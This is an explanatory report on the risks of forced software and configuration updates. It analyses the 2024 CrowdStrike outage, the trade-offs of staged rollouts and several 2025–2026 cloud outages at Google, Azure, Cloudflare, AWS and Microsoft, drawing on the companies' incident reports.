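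By the end of 2025, post-quantum encryption protected 52% of human web traffic in Cloudflare's data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), with sudden jumps in some regions after Apple turned it on by default in iPhone software. By April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) put the share at more than two thirds. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) gives the latest figure, 57.3% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 32.0% a year earlier. That figure includes bots, many of which run on software that no browser maker updates, so it isn't a decline from the share of human traffic. Bots made about 35% of requests, and if at least two thirds of human requests were still protected, then at most about 40% of bot requests were.

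These percentages cover only connections between visitors and Cloudflare. When Cloudflare needs something from the website's own server (the origin), it opens a second connection, which may use older encryption even if the visitor's connection was post-quantum. Cloudflare tests which methods each origin supports and prefers a post-quantum one where it can, but the website's owner has to upgrade the server, with the usual delays.

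In February 2026, Cloudflare began publishing the share of its customers' origins that support the new method (Cloudflare, 2026). GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) points out that this figure can't be compared directly with the share of visitors' requests. A website with a million requests a day counts a million times in the request chart, while its single server counts once in the origin chart. A few big websites could therefore make the web look well protected in the request chart even if most small servers still needed upgrading.

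On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027 because AI was speeding up the relevant research. New mathematics from Anthropic had also raised doubts about the post-quantum replacements, but the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist and more time than the life of the galaxy, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026).

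The success of post-quantum defaults only partly sets a precedent for patches. A connection can fall back to the old method when the other side is out of date, so the new method rarely forces anyone to change anything else. But a patch often has to remove the old behaviour, which breaks programs that depend on it.

### What the operator can't repair

Under what cloud companies call shared responsibility, the operator secures what it runs and customers secure what they put on top. Customers can end up with more of this work than they expect. After Spectre, AWS protected its customers' virtual machines from one another, but it found that operating system patches couldn't adequately separate programs within an older type of machine. It urged customers who needed that separation to move to a newer type, since only they could rebuild the systems inside their machines.

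Customers can also opt out of central repair without meaning to. AWS installed the Spectre fixes on the Windows 10 desktops it rented out, but customers who had changed the default update settings had to install them by hand. At Google, customers who had set their data-processing systems to use an exact software version had to change that setting or recreate the systems to get the fixes. Both groups had probably chosen these settings to keep their systems stable.

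Old application code is even harder for operators to fix. An operator can replace the operating system under a 20-year-old billing program, but it can't safely rewrite the program because it doesn't know what the program is supposed to do. If the flaw is in the program itself, an edge company can at most filter out known attacks.

Operators can't fix stolen passwords or bad settings with a patch. In 2024 criminals used stolen passwords to take data from customers of Snowflake, a cloud data company. In 2019 an intruder got past a misconfigured firewall and copied Capital One's records on about 100 million people, which the bank kept on AWS. Operators can reduce these risks by requiring a second login step or choosing safer default settings, but they often can't tell a mistake from something the customer intended.

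Moving to the cloud doesn't always remove the old server. Many organizations that use Exchange Online keep a local Exchange server to manage accounts, and Microsoft told them in June 2026 to patch it even if they used it for nothing else. Other systems can't move because they control equipment on the premises or have to stay off the internet. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends considering isolation for Exchange servers that have to stay in use after support ends, and keeping the Emergency Mitigation service on. That service needs a connection to Microsoft, so if an administrator cuts a supported server off from the internet completely, someone has to copy the mitigation script to it and run it by hand.

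## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Like Microsoft's emergency mitigations for Exchange, CrowdStrike's detection content reaches customers' machines automatically. On 19 July 2024, one faulty content file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries and 9-1-1 dispatch systems were disrupted, according to a statement to a US congressional hearing (Swalwell, 2024, *Hearing Statement of Cybersecurity & Infrastructure Protection Subcommittee Ranking Member Eric Swalwell*). CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but some machines stayed down for days.

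### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

Part of CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows that controls memory, files and hardware for every other program. If an ordinary program tries to read memory that doesn't exist, Windows can close it and keep running, but if kernel code does the same, Windows stops the whole computer.

The fault involved named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Attackers can abuse them, so in February 2024 CrowdStrike added a "template type" for watching them to its sensor. A template type has a fixed number of fields, which CrowdStrike's engineers fill in to make detection rules. The company's cloud sends the rules to customers in numbered "channel files". The rules for named pipes went out in Channel File 291.

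According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the form had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never looked up the missing value.

On 19 July, the failure unfolded as follows:

1. CrowdStrike prepared two new rules. One of them had a specific criterion in the 21st field.
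2. The Content Validator, a program that checks rules before release, passed both. It compared them with the form's written definition, which listed 21 fields, and not with the code that supplied 20 values.
3. CrowdStrike's cloud sent out the new file, and sensors saved it to disk.
4. The next time Windows notified a sensor of named-pipe activity, the sensor looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20 memory addresses. It picked up whatever number happened to lie just past the end of the list.
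5. The sensor treated that number as an address and tried to read from it. The address wasn't valid, so Windows crashed.

The code checked only whether the address was zero, which is how programs mark an empty entry, before using it. The stray number wasn't zero, so it passed the check.

The mismatch in field counts had been in the sensor program since February, and the July file was the first to trigger it. The shorter explanation in CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, makes the July file sound like the source of the mismatch.

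Several rounds of testing, including 12 automated test cases and a stress test on 5 March, missed the fault because they all used a wildcard in the 21st field. The first four named-pipe rules, released between March and April, worked. By July, CrowdStrike was relying on the March test, the validator and the success of those rules, and apparently nobody loaded the new file into a working sensor before releasing it. Testing it on one Windows machine would probably have revealed the problem.

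Microsoft's certification couldn't have caught it either. CrowdStrike puts each new version of the sensor through Microsoft's tests with the channel files that exist at the time, but content written later reaches the same kernel driver without further certification.

### From release to recovery

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February 2024 | CrowdStrike releases sensor version 7.11, which contains the mismatch |
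| 19 July, 04:09 UTC | CrowdStrike releases the faulty file |
| 19 July, 05:27 UTC | CrowdStrike withdraws it |
| 22 July | CrowdStrike introduces automated repair methods |
| 24 July | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online, compared with before the update |
| 29 July | About 99% are online |

The file could crash only Windows machines that ran version 7.11 or later and were online during those 78 minutes. It was just after midnight in New York and early morning in London, so many office computers there were presumably switched off and unaffected. Servers and other machines that run all night were still exposed, as were office computers in Sydney, where it was Friday afternoon.

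Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. That is an average of nearly 110,000 machines for each minute the update was available. Microsoft didn't explain how it made the estimate, but it can't be a simple count of crash reports, because Microsoft collects only a sample of these, from customers who choose to send them.

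CrowdStrike's recovery figures compare the number of sensors online with the number a week earlier. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% on 29 July is hard to distinguish from a full recovery. The 97% on 24 July overstates how many of the crashed machines had recovered, because the total includes machines that never crashed. If half of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors had crashed, for example, 97% overall would mean that 6% of the crashed machines were still offline after five days. A sensor could also be online before the business systems on its machine were back to normal.

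### Why withdrawing the file didn't repair crashed machines

When CrowdStrike withdrew the file, machines that hadn't yet received it were safe, but crashed machines still had a copy on disk. The sensor starts before most other software so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. Each time Windows restarted, the sensor read the same file and Windows crashed again, often before the machine could connect to the internet and download a replacement.

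Restarting sometimes worked, if the machine connected to the internet before it crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* advised customers to plug machines into a wired network before restarting, because a wired connection starts considerably faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine still crashed, someone had to start it in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, find the CrowdStrike folder and delete the file.

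Microsoft warned in its repair instructions, *KB5042421*, that users might first have to enter a BitLocker recovery key, a long code that unlocks an encrypted disk. An organization that kept these keys on a crashed server would have had to repair that server first. Microsoft also released a tool that started machines from separate boot media, such as a USB stick, and sped up the repair, but somebody still had to go to most physical computers in person.

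A company did no work to install the file, but if 5,000 of its computers crashed and each took 15 minutes to repair, the repairs would take 1,250 hours. Ten technicians working 12-hour days would need more than ten days.

One weakness of the timing model is that it gives every bad patch a fixed recovery cost. A single customer that installs a bad patch can call on the vendor and outside contractors for help. When millions of machines fail in the same hour, every affected customer wants that help at once, so the recovery cost per machine is likely to rise.

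### Version settings that didn't cover the file

The settings that let customers run an older version of the sensor program didn't apply to Channel File 291. Mount Holyoke College's *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* describes a default that keeps machines one version behind and CrowdStrike's recommendation to stay within two versions to remain covered by its warranty against breaches. An administrator who followed this advice could still receive the faulty file at the same time as everyone else.

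Staying two versions behind didn't avoid the underlying mistake either. According to the college's guide, there are normally about ten sensor releases a year. At that rate, the version two behind the newest in July 2024 was more recent than February's 7.11 and contained the same mismatch. Waiting reveals a fault only if someone else triggers it first, and nobody did for 142 days. A customer following the Australian health agency's four-week timetable would have installed the flawed program long before July.

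CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, so customers would have avoided the crash if they had been able to delay content updates by two hours.

### What a staged release would have changed

If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines that eventually received it, and had stopped the release there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The table compares a few ways of releasing the file, assuming that CrowdStrike's staff would still have taken 78 minutes to notice the problem and withdraw it. The staged releases in the middle two rows go to 1% of machines immediately, 10% after 30 minutes, 50% after 60 minutes and 100% after 90 minutes.

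| Arrangement | Machines that receive the file |
|---|---|
| Everyone at once, as happened | 8.5 million |
| Four stages, stopped by staff after 78 minutes | 4.25 million |
| Four stages, stopped automatically after 15 minutes | 85,000 |
| A first group of 1%, then a two-hour wait; stopped by staff after 78 minutes | 85,000 |

Releasing an update in stages that widen on a timer therefore helps little if people react slowly. Staff might also take longer than 78 minutes to notice the problem if there were 85,000 crashes instead of 8.5 million, because fewer customers would be calling.

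Stopping a rollout automatically requires a health signal, a measurement that changes when machines fail. A machine stuck in a crash loop may be unable to report anything, so the vendor has to watch for machines that stop reporting. Machines also stop reporting for ordinary reasons, such as people closing their laptops. If 1% of them normally do so in any ten minutes, about 850 of the first 85,000 would stop reporting even after a perfect update. The July file would have cut off reports from nearly the whole group, a drop too large to confuse with normal behavior.

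Rarer faults are harder to detect. A fault that crashes one machine in a thousand would crash 8,500 in a full release but only 85 in the first group, and people switching off their machines at lunch could easily cause as many to stop reporting. The vendor can compare the group with similar machines that haven't received the update, or wait until the update reaches a larger group.

The waiting period leaves customers exposed when attackers are already using the technique that the new content detects. As an invented example, suppose a break-in does as much damage as 100 crashed machines, and one file in 10,000 would crash 8.5 million machines without staging but only 85,000 with it. Staging then prevents an average of about 840 crashes per file, which equals the damage from 8.4 break-ins. Waiting is worthwhile if it allows fewer than 8.4 additional break-ins per file on average.

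| Break-ins per hour that the new content would prevent | Longest worthwhile wait if 1 file in 10,000 is bad | Longest worthwhile wait if 1 file in 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4 hours | 35 days |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 3.5 days |
| 1,000 | 30 seconds | 50 minutes |

During a fast-spreading attack, a vendor with very reliable content should therefore send it to everyone almost immediately. But engineers writing rules during an attack are rushed and more likely to make mistakes, which is a reason to keep at least a short wait. The figures are also based on the assumption that 8.5 million crashes are exactly 100 times as bad as 85,000. This probably understates the harm from a faster release, since a hospital that loses every computer has none to fall back on.

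The 19 July update had no such urgency. CrowdStrike describes the file as part of its regular operations, intended to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Sending it to most computers a day later would have reduced customers' protection very little.

### How much one outage can show

The one-in-10,000 figure is invented because a real failure rate can't be calculated from the outage alone. Estimating one requires knowing how many content files CrowdStrike and its competitors had released without trouble. Even with that number, the estimate would be very uncertain, because one failure in a given period is compatible with a true average of between about 0.025 and 5.6 failures per period (a 95% confidence interval). The highest plausible rate is therefore over 200 times the lowest.

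The benefits of fast content delivery are just as hard to measure. CrowdStrike argues that attackers now move so quickly that defenders need content at the same speed. This is reasonable, but the company's published reports on the outage contain no estimate of how many break-ins such content had prevented, or how many more would have succeeded if it had arrived a day later. A fair judgement of forced updates would have to consider the break-ins prevented as well as the 8.5 million crashes.

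The file was also unusual for a forced update because it didn't fix a security flaw, it went to everyone at once, and a kernel driver read it. A faulty browser update usually crashes only the browser, so the computer can still download a fix. The outage is therefore much stronger evidence against sending untested content to the kernel without a staged rollout than against updating browsers automatically.

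Even a single case can disprove some general claims, though. The outage showed that withdrawing a faulty update within 78 minutes doesn't necessarily undo the damage, and that software can contain a fault that a long series of successful updates never triggered.

### CrowdStrike's remedies

CrowdStrike's analysis lists six problems. Fixing any one of the first five in time would probably have prevented the crashes. The fix for the sixth limits how far a fault can spread.

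| Problem | Remedy and date |
|---|---|
| Nothing checked that the form and the code had the same number of inputs | An automatic check when CrowdStrike builds the sensor, in use from 27 July 2024 |
| The sensor could read past the end of the list | A check on the list's length, added on 25 July; wide release planned by 9 August |
| Tests used only a wildcard in the 21st field | Tests with a specific criterion in every field |
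| The validator assumed that the sensor supplied 21 values | Further checks, planned by 19 August |
| CrowdStrike tested the first rule of each type in this way, but not later ones | Tests for every new rule |
| New rules went to everyone at once | Staged release, with more control for customers |

The five checks were not fully independent. The validator compared rules with a definition that didn't match the code, and the tests didn't cover the one field where the mismatch mattered. More checks help mainly if they don't share the same wrong assumption. The length check is the most valuable because it protects the machine even if everyone has miscounted.

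CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes the changes the company had made by July 2025. A new distribution system releases content in stages and uses automated health signals. Customers can set different schedules for test machines, office computers and critical systems, and can "pin" a machine to a particular version of the content. The sensor can also detect repeated crashes and automatically switch the machine into safe mode. If this works as described, it would have directly addressed the crash loop, but the post includes no test results.

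Pinning brings back the institutional lag that CrowdStrike designed its system to avoid. A bank that approves new content every two weeks will be safe from another faulty update like Channel File 291, but its computers will lack rules that detect new attacks for up to two weeks. The post doesn't report how many customers delay content or for how long. Delaying content by a few hours on critical machines would give most of the protection with a much shorter gap in detection, if other customers accept the content sooner.

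### Microsoft's rules and remote repair

Microsoft groups its response under the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to prevent widespread failures and make them easier to repair. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes a September 2024 meeting with security vendors about safer ways of releasing updates, including sharing data and tools. Microsoft later made some of these practices a condition for its partner vendors, which must release updates gradually to successive groups of machines, monitor the results and test their incident response plans, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). If Microsoft enforces these requirements, they will matter more than CrowdStrike's improvements, because the next faulty file may well come from another company.

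Microsoft has also tried to remove the need to visit each broken computer. With quick machine recovery, a computer that can't start opens a small repair system, connects to the internet and looks for a fix from Microsoft. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reported that IT administrators would have full control over the feature. According to Microsoft, by December 2026 they could manage these repairs through the same policy as ordinary Windows updates, with automatic or manual approval. Manual approval could leave computers broken until someone is available to approve the repair.

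Point-in-time restore, another repair tool, returns a computer to an earlier state. It became generally available for Windows 11 in July 2026 (Campus Technology, *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11*, 2026). A copy of the system from before 04:09 on 19 July 2024 would not have contained the faulty file. In November, Giret reported that Microsoft was adding a further recovery option, Cloud Rebuild, to the repair system (*Microsoft Releases November 2016 Patch Tuesday Updates*, 2026). Remote repair still needs a network connection, so if a bad update breaks the network driver, someone will have to go to the machine.

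### Should security products stay in the kernel?

The outage revived an old argument about whether security companies should put code in the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why many of them, including Microsoft, do. A kernel driver can observe the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs. It is also harder to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator privileges, and it can sometimes process heavy network traffic faster.

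The drawback of running in the kernel is that code there can't fail and restart like an ordinary program. Microsoft recommends a compromise, in which a small kernel driver collects data and blocks attacks while the rest of the product runs in user mode, where ordinary programs run. The parts that read new content belong in user mode, because content changes often and may contain mistakes. Microsoft had done something similar with its own code that reads font files.

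With that design, Channel File 291 would have crashed one CrowdStrike program and left Windows running, but the machine might have lost some of its protection, especially if the program crashed every time it read the file. A hospital would almost certainly prefer this to a computer that won't start. The choice is less obvious for a machine that holds valuable secrets, because an attacker who learned how to crash the program could turn off part of the machine's defences without causing a blue screen that would alert someone.

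CrowdStrike's main objection to leaving the kernel is that attackers operate there too, using weaknesses in the tens of thousands of legitimate drivers that have kernel access. In July 2025 it called kernel access "critical" and said it would adopt user-mode alternatives only if they worked as well. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in its existing design, but its objection is a good reason to keep some code in the kernel to watch for these attacks. The objection doesn't show that the code that interprets frequently changing rules must also be there.

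Microsoft began a private trial of an alternative, the Windows endpoint security platform, in July 2025 (announced in *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025)) and released it for general use on 17 November 2026. The platform notifies security products running in user mode of activity on the computer and lets them block it. According to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026), eight vendors plan to use it. Bitdefender and Sophos expected to have products ready by the end of 2026, CrowdStrike in the first quarter of 2027 and the slowest vendors by the middle of that year. Microsoft's own Defender was due to be available only as a preview in the first quarter of 2027.

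More than two years after the outage, Falcon still depended on its kernel driver, and it will probably keep using one. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, describes the vendors' move as partial, and a CrowdStrike executive said that Microsoft's platform would "augment" Falcon's kernel-level protection. The first release covers files, running programs, the Windows settings database and some other internal objects. Microsoft doesn't list network traffic, which many vendors monitor with kernel drivers. Microsoft announced the platform for Windows 11, but the 2024 outage also hit servers.

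The move is complicated because Microsoft's Defender competes with the products of the companies that would depend on its new platform. Cimpanu reports that Microsoft involved those companies in the design partly to avoid accusations of favouring its own product. They will still need Microsoft to add any new kind of monitoring they want, which could slow their response to a new type of attack.

The platform could also create a new shared point of failure. In July 2024, CrowdStrike's mistake didn't affect computers protected by Sophos because the two companies used separate drivers. Once both rely on the same Microsoft interface, a bad Windows update could disable both products at once. Microsoft has built in ways to recover when a faulty security product or its rules stop Windows from starting properly, but Microsoft would have to find and repair any fault in the interface itself.

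## Cloud outages caused by changes pushed worldwide

A cloud company can undo a bad change on its own servers centrally, so its outages usually last hours, whereas some computers in the CrowdStrike outage stayed down for days. But a single change can reach every customer within seconds. Operators' incident reports only partly support a common explanation for the large cloud outages of 2025, which is that companies release code in stages but send configuration changes everywhere at once.

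### Google, Azure and Cloudflare in 2025

On 12 June 2025, the program that checks Google Cloud requests against each customer's limits crashed in every region. Google had added a new check on 29 May and released the code one region at a time, according to the incident report that Ventrata, a Google customer, copied to its status page. But the new code ran only when the database contained a particular kind of policy, and none existed during the rollout. On 12 June an automated update added one with blank fields. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and the program crashed when it read the blanks.

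In passages that Willison (2025) quotes, Google admits that the code didn't handle errors properly and had no feature flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on in one region first. In its preliminary account, reposted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), Google said the outage lasted three hours and all regions but one recovered after two. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists almost seven and a half hours, the time until Google closed the entry on its status page.

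Azure Front Door, the Microsoft service that directs web traffic to customers' sites and to many of Microsoft's own, failed on 29 October 2025. According to Microsoft's review, a customer made valid changes to its settings, but two versions of Microsoft's management software processed them and produced incompatible data. Microsoft sent this data out in stages, with a health check and a wait of about a minute at each stage. The servers took about five minutes to crash, so the data had reached most of them before the first one crashed. By then Microsoft's system had also saved the bad data as its emergency "last known good" copy.

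Cloudflare's chief executive, Prince (2025), explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the outage began while engineers were gradually changing access permissions on a group of database servers. Every five minutes, a query on those servers produced a list of traits that Cloudflare's software uses to tell bots from people. Wherever the new permissions applied, the query returned duplicates. The software had room for 200 traits and normally used about 60. When a list with more than 200 arrived, the newer version of the software crashed instead of keeping the old list.

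Cloudflare had rolled out the permission change in stages, but not the file that depended on it. Good and bad files alternated at first, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers didn't stop new files going out until 14:24. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings in the meantime, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was also down.

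The table includes two later Cloudflare outages, which the following sections describe.

| Outage | Duration | Share affected | How the operator stopped it | Promised repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | About 3 hours | Every region | Bypassed the faulty check | Copy global data in stages; let requests through if the check fails |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Over 8 hours | Most server sites received the bad data | Blocked new changes and restored an older configuration | Finish processing each change before calling it healthy; restore servers faster |
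| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | About 3 hours, with some effects for 2.5 more | Most core traffic | Stopped new files, sent out an old one and restarted the software | Check the company's own files as strictly as customers' input; add more kill switches |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | 25 minutes | 28% of web traffic | Reversed the change | Stage configuration changes; keep traffic flowing when a file is bad |
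| Cloudflare, 20 February 2026 | 6 hours 7 minutes | 25% of customer-owned address blocks | Stopped the faulty task, then restored the addresses | Stop unusually large or fast changes automatically |

### The React outage of 5 December 2025

On 29 November 2025, a researcher reported a flaw in the server software of React, a tool for building websites. The flaw let an attacker run code on a vulnerable server by sending one web request, without logging in. By 1 December the React team had a fix and was working privately with hosting companies, and on 3 December it published both the fix and the flaw (React Team, *Critical Security Vulnerability in React Server Components*, 2025).

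Cloudflare put a blocking rule in place at 17:00 GMT on 2 December for all customers whose traffic passed through its firewall, including those on free plans. This gave them some protection before most could have known they needed it. Cloudflare (2025) reports that it saw no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement. Fastly, a competitor, released a similar rule the same day and later turned on blocking by default for all customers of its newer firewall (Fastly's *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025)).

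A working exploit for React2Shell was available within 30 hours of the patch, according to *React2Shell Reflections* (Jones, 2026). JPCERT/CC, Japan's incident response team, described a victim that several groups attacked within a short time, including one that defaced its website (*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell*, 2026).

Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counted 582 million requests that matched the company's rules by 11 December. Many came from scanning tools, including some that security companies use, and many presumably went to websites that didn't have the flaw. The rules must have prevented far fewer break-ins than that, and Cloudflare doesn't estimate how many.

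The rule had a gap because Cloudflare's firewall held only the first 128 KB of a request in memory for inspection, while websites built with Next.js, a common React framework, accept up to 1 MB by default. An attacker could try to hide the harmful part beyond the first 128 KB. On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers began raising the limit to 1 MB through the company's gradual release system (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules didn't support the new limit. They didn't need the tool then, so they switched it off through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds.

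The outage then unfolded as follows:

1. The engineers used a "kill switch", a standard way of disabling a misbehaving rule. They had used it many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules.
2. The software correctly skipped the second set of rules.
3. It then looked for the results of the rules it had skipped. There were none, and it stopped with an error.
4. Every request to an affected website returned an error page, apart from a few test addresses.

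The programming mistake had been in the code for years. It affected customers who still used the older version of Cloudflare's software with its main set of firewall rules. The change took effect worldwide between 08:47 and 08:48, automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers reversed it at 09:11. The change and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, so people spent nearly all of the 25 minutes working out what to do.

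Cloudflare made three changes in response to the React flaw, and the least urgent one caused the outage.

| Change | How it went out | Cost of waiting an hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to block the attack, 2 December | Across the network | Small before disclosure, high afterwards | No reported outage |
| Higher inspection limit, 5 December | In stages | Moderate | No reported outage |
| Switching off the test tool, 5 December | Everywhere within seconds | Close to nothing | 28% of traffic failed |

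Cloudflare could have switched the tool off in stages, or left it broken for the morning, while the blocking rule stayed in place. At worst, this would have delayed the higher limit. Cloudflare found that 99% of the matching requests it measured were no larger than 66.5 KB, which would have fitted within the old limit. That figure understates the danger, because the firewall couldn't recognize an attack in a part of a request it hadn't inspected, and anyone who learned of the limit could have padded a request to hide an attack beyond it. Even so, the gap was serious enough to justify raising the limit within hours, but not switching off a test tool everywhere within seconds.

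Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan published two weeks later, says the change was made to get ahead of attackers. This makes the outage sound more like a consequence of fast protection than the first report does. Urgency may still have played a part, since people in a hurry are more likely to use the fastest tool.

A staged switch-off would probably have limited the damage, but that depends on which users received it first. *Scaling with safety* (Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues) describes how Cloudflare's release system monitors error rates and automatically reverses bad code. In one example, errors must stay below 0.1% of requests over ten minutes. If 28% of requests in the first group had started failing, the error rate would have passed that threshold in about two seconds. But Cloudflare normally releases new code to its own employees first and then to free customers,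 whose firewall rules differ from the set involved in the outage. Free customers might have seen no errors, and the change would then have moved on to paying customers with no problem detected.

Cloudflare also promised to make more of its systems "fail open", letting traffic through when a component breaks. This is clearly better than an outage for a bot detector, but the choice is less clear for the firewall on 5 December. Failing open would have kept the websites up, but unpatched ones would have had no protection from the React attack for 25 minutes while attackers were scanning the internet for them. A shop that had already updated React would prefer to stay online, while a hospital that hadn't might be better off with an error page. Cloudflare said that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open.

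### Outages without a bad configuration change

Cloudflare had another outage on 20 February 2026 while carrying out its repair plan. Some customers own blocks of internet addresses, which Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet so that traffic can find them. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers had written a task to automate the risky manual process of removing blocks that customers no longer wanted on Cloudflare. The task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but a mistake in the request made the server return all the customers' blocks, and the task began deleting them.

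The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that pace it would have withdrawn them all in a little over three hours. The task worked through the list gradually, which limited the damage, but nothing stopped it automatically. Most of the six-hour outage was recovery time, because some customers had also lost other settings and couldn't restore their service themselves.

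The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 disrupted Outlook, Teams and other services around the world. At its worst, more than 80% of the servers in an important network gateway stopped responding, according to Spiker (2026) in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. Microsoft traced the failure to a bug in a software change that it had begun rolling out in July. The change had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble before heavier traffic and reduced server capacity exposed the bug. Microsoft's tests had missed the bug because they used a different mix of traffic and less powerful machines.

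Microsoft's automatic recovery made the outage worse by moving work from failed servers to healthy ones and overloading those too, as traffic data from the monitoring company Kentik show in CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. More stages in the July rollout would have helped only if one of them had included November's traffic.

Automated maintenance, rather than a new release, caused the AWS outage of 19–20 October 2025. AWS uses automated programs to maintain the address records that let other software find its DynamoDB database service. By AWS's account, one of these programs was running late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. Another program then deleted the old set because it was out of date, which left the service in Northern Virginia with no addresses. DynamoDB was back within three hours, but other AWS services that depended on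 it took more than 14 hours to recover fully.

That fault was confined to one AWS region, yet it disrupted companies in many countries because so many relied on that region. Banning every forced update would not have prevented it. Physical faults can also disrupt services, on a smaller scale. Google's Oregon region had problems for over two hours in August 2026 after work on fibre-optic cables reduced its network capacity (Google Cloud, 2026), and in October a power failure at a London data centre disrupted services for about six hours (Google Cloud, 2026). Workloads in Google's other regions kept running during the Oregon incident, so customers with a second copy there could switch to it. After a bad global change, a second region with the same provider may also be down.

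### Do configuration changes bypass the safeguards for code?

Cloudflare attributes its two outages in 2025 to releasing new settings faster than new code. New code had to pass several checks before it served worldwide traffic, while new settings reached 90% of servers within seconds. This difference is a weaker explanation for the seven software failures as a whole.

| Outage | Did a change skip the stages that new code goes through? |
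|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Yes, the policy data did, although the faulty code had passed through them |
| AWS, October 2025 | No, nobody had released a change |
| Azure Front Door, October 2025 | No, the configuration had its own stages, but they were too short |
| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Yes |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Yes |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Partly: new code caused the failure, and each deletion it made took effect at once |
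| Microsoft, November 2026 | No, an ordinary software change failed months later |

In the three clearest cases, a configuration change exposed a fault in code that Cloudflare or Google had already released. Google's faulty code had been in use for up to two weeks, and the code behind Cloudflare's December outage had been in use for years. A staged release tests code only against the data and traffic that exist at the time. CrowdStrike's sensor passed its tests for the same reason. Releasing the code more slowly would have done little to prevent the outages. Staging the configuration changes would have tested the old code with the new data on a few machines first.

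The Azure outage shows that the stages also have to last longer than the fault takes to appear. If Microsoft had waited ten minutes instead of one after the first group, that group's servers would have crashed before the data went any further. A ten-minute wait is usually acceptable for a configuration change that blocks an attack. However, no practical waiting period would have caught the bug behind Microsoft's 2026 outage.

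Code can also limit the damage by handling bad data safely. On 18 November, Cloudflare's software could have rejected the oversized file and kept its previous list of bot traits, which would have kept websites up even if nobody had noticed the problem. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it finished both kinds of repair in April 2026. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually with automatic reversal, and its systems fall back on the last working configuration where they can. Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November mistake to affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible but remains a prediction until a similar mistake happens.

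### How often do changes fail?

The operators wrote nearly all of these accounts themselves. They have the best records, and Cloudflare published the faulty lines of code, so outsiders can easily examine its explanations. But the accounts sometimes disagree. Prince's timeline has the main November failure lasting from 11:28 to 14:30, about three hours, while the repair plan a month later gives two hours and ten minutes. The plan also calls the trigger an automatic update to the bot detector and doesn't mention the database permissions. Ayobami (2026) reported in *Global outage* that Microsoft blamed a recent network change the day after its 2026 outage. Microsoft described the July bug only later.

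ThousandEyes, an outside monitoring company, recorded server errors from about 11:30 on 18 November, which fits Prince's account (*Cloudflare Outage Analysis*, 2025). It relied on Cloudflare's report for the cause of the errors because it can't see inside Cloudflare's software.

A more serious problem, as with CrowdStrike's content files, is that companies rarely count the changes that work. Five days after the React outage, for example, Cloudflare released another emergency set of React rules and recorded it in a short changelog entry (Cloudflare's *WAF Release*, 2025). *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) and similar lists also leave out successful changes, so they can show which causes were common among outages but not how risky each kind of change is.

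Suppose, as an invented example, that a company makes 100,000 configuration changes and 2,600 software releases a year, and that two of the configuration changes and one of the releases cause outages. Configuration changes then cause twice as many outages as releases, but a release is about 19 times more likely to cause one than a configuration change is. The number of outages matters to a customer who wants fewer of them, but an engineer deciding how to send out the next change needs to know the risk per change.

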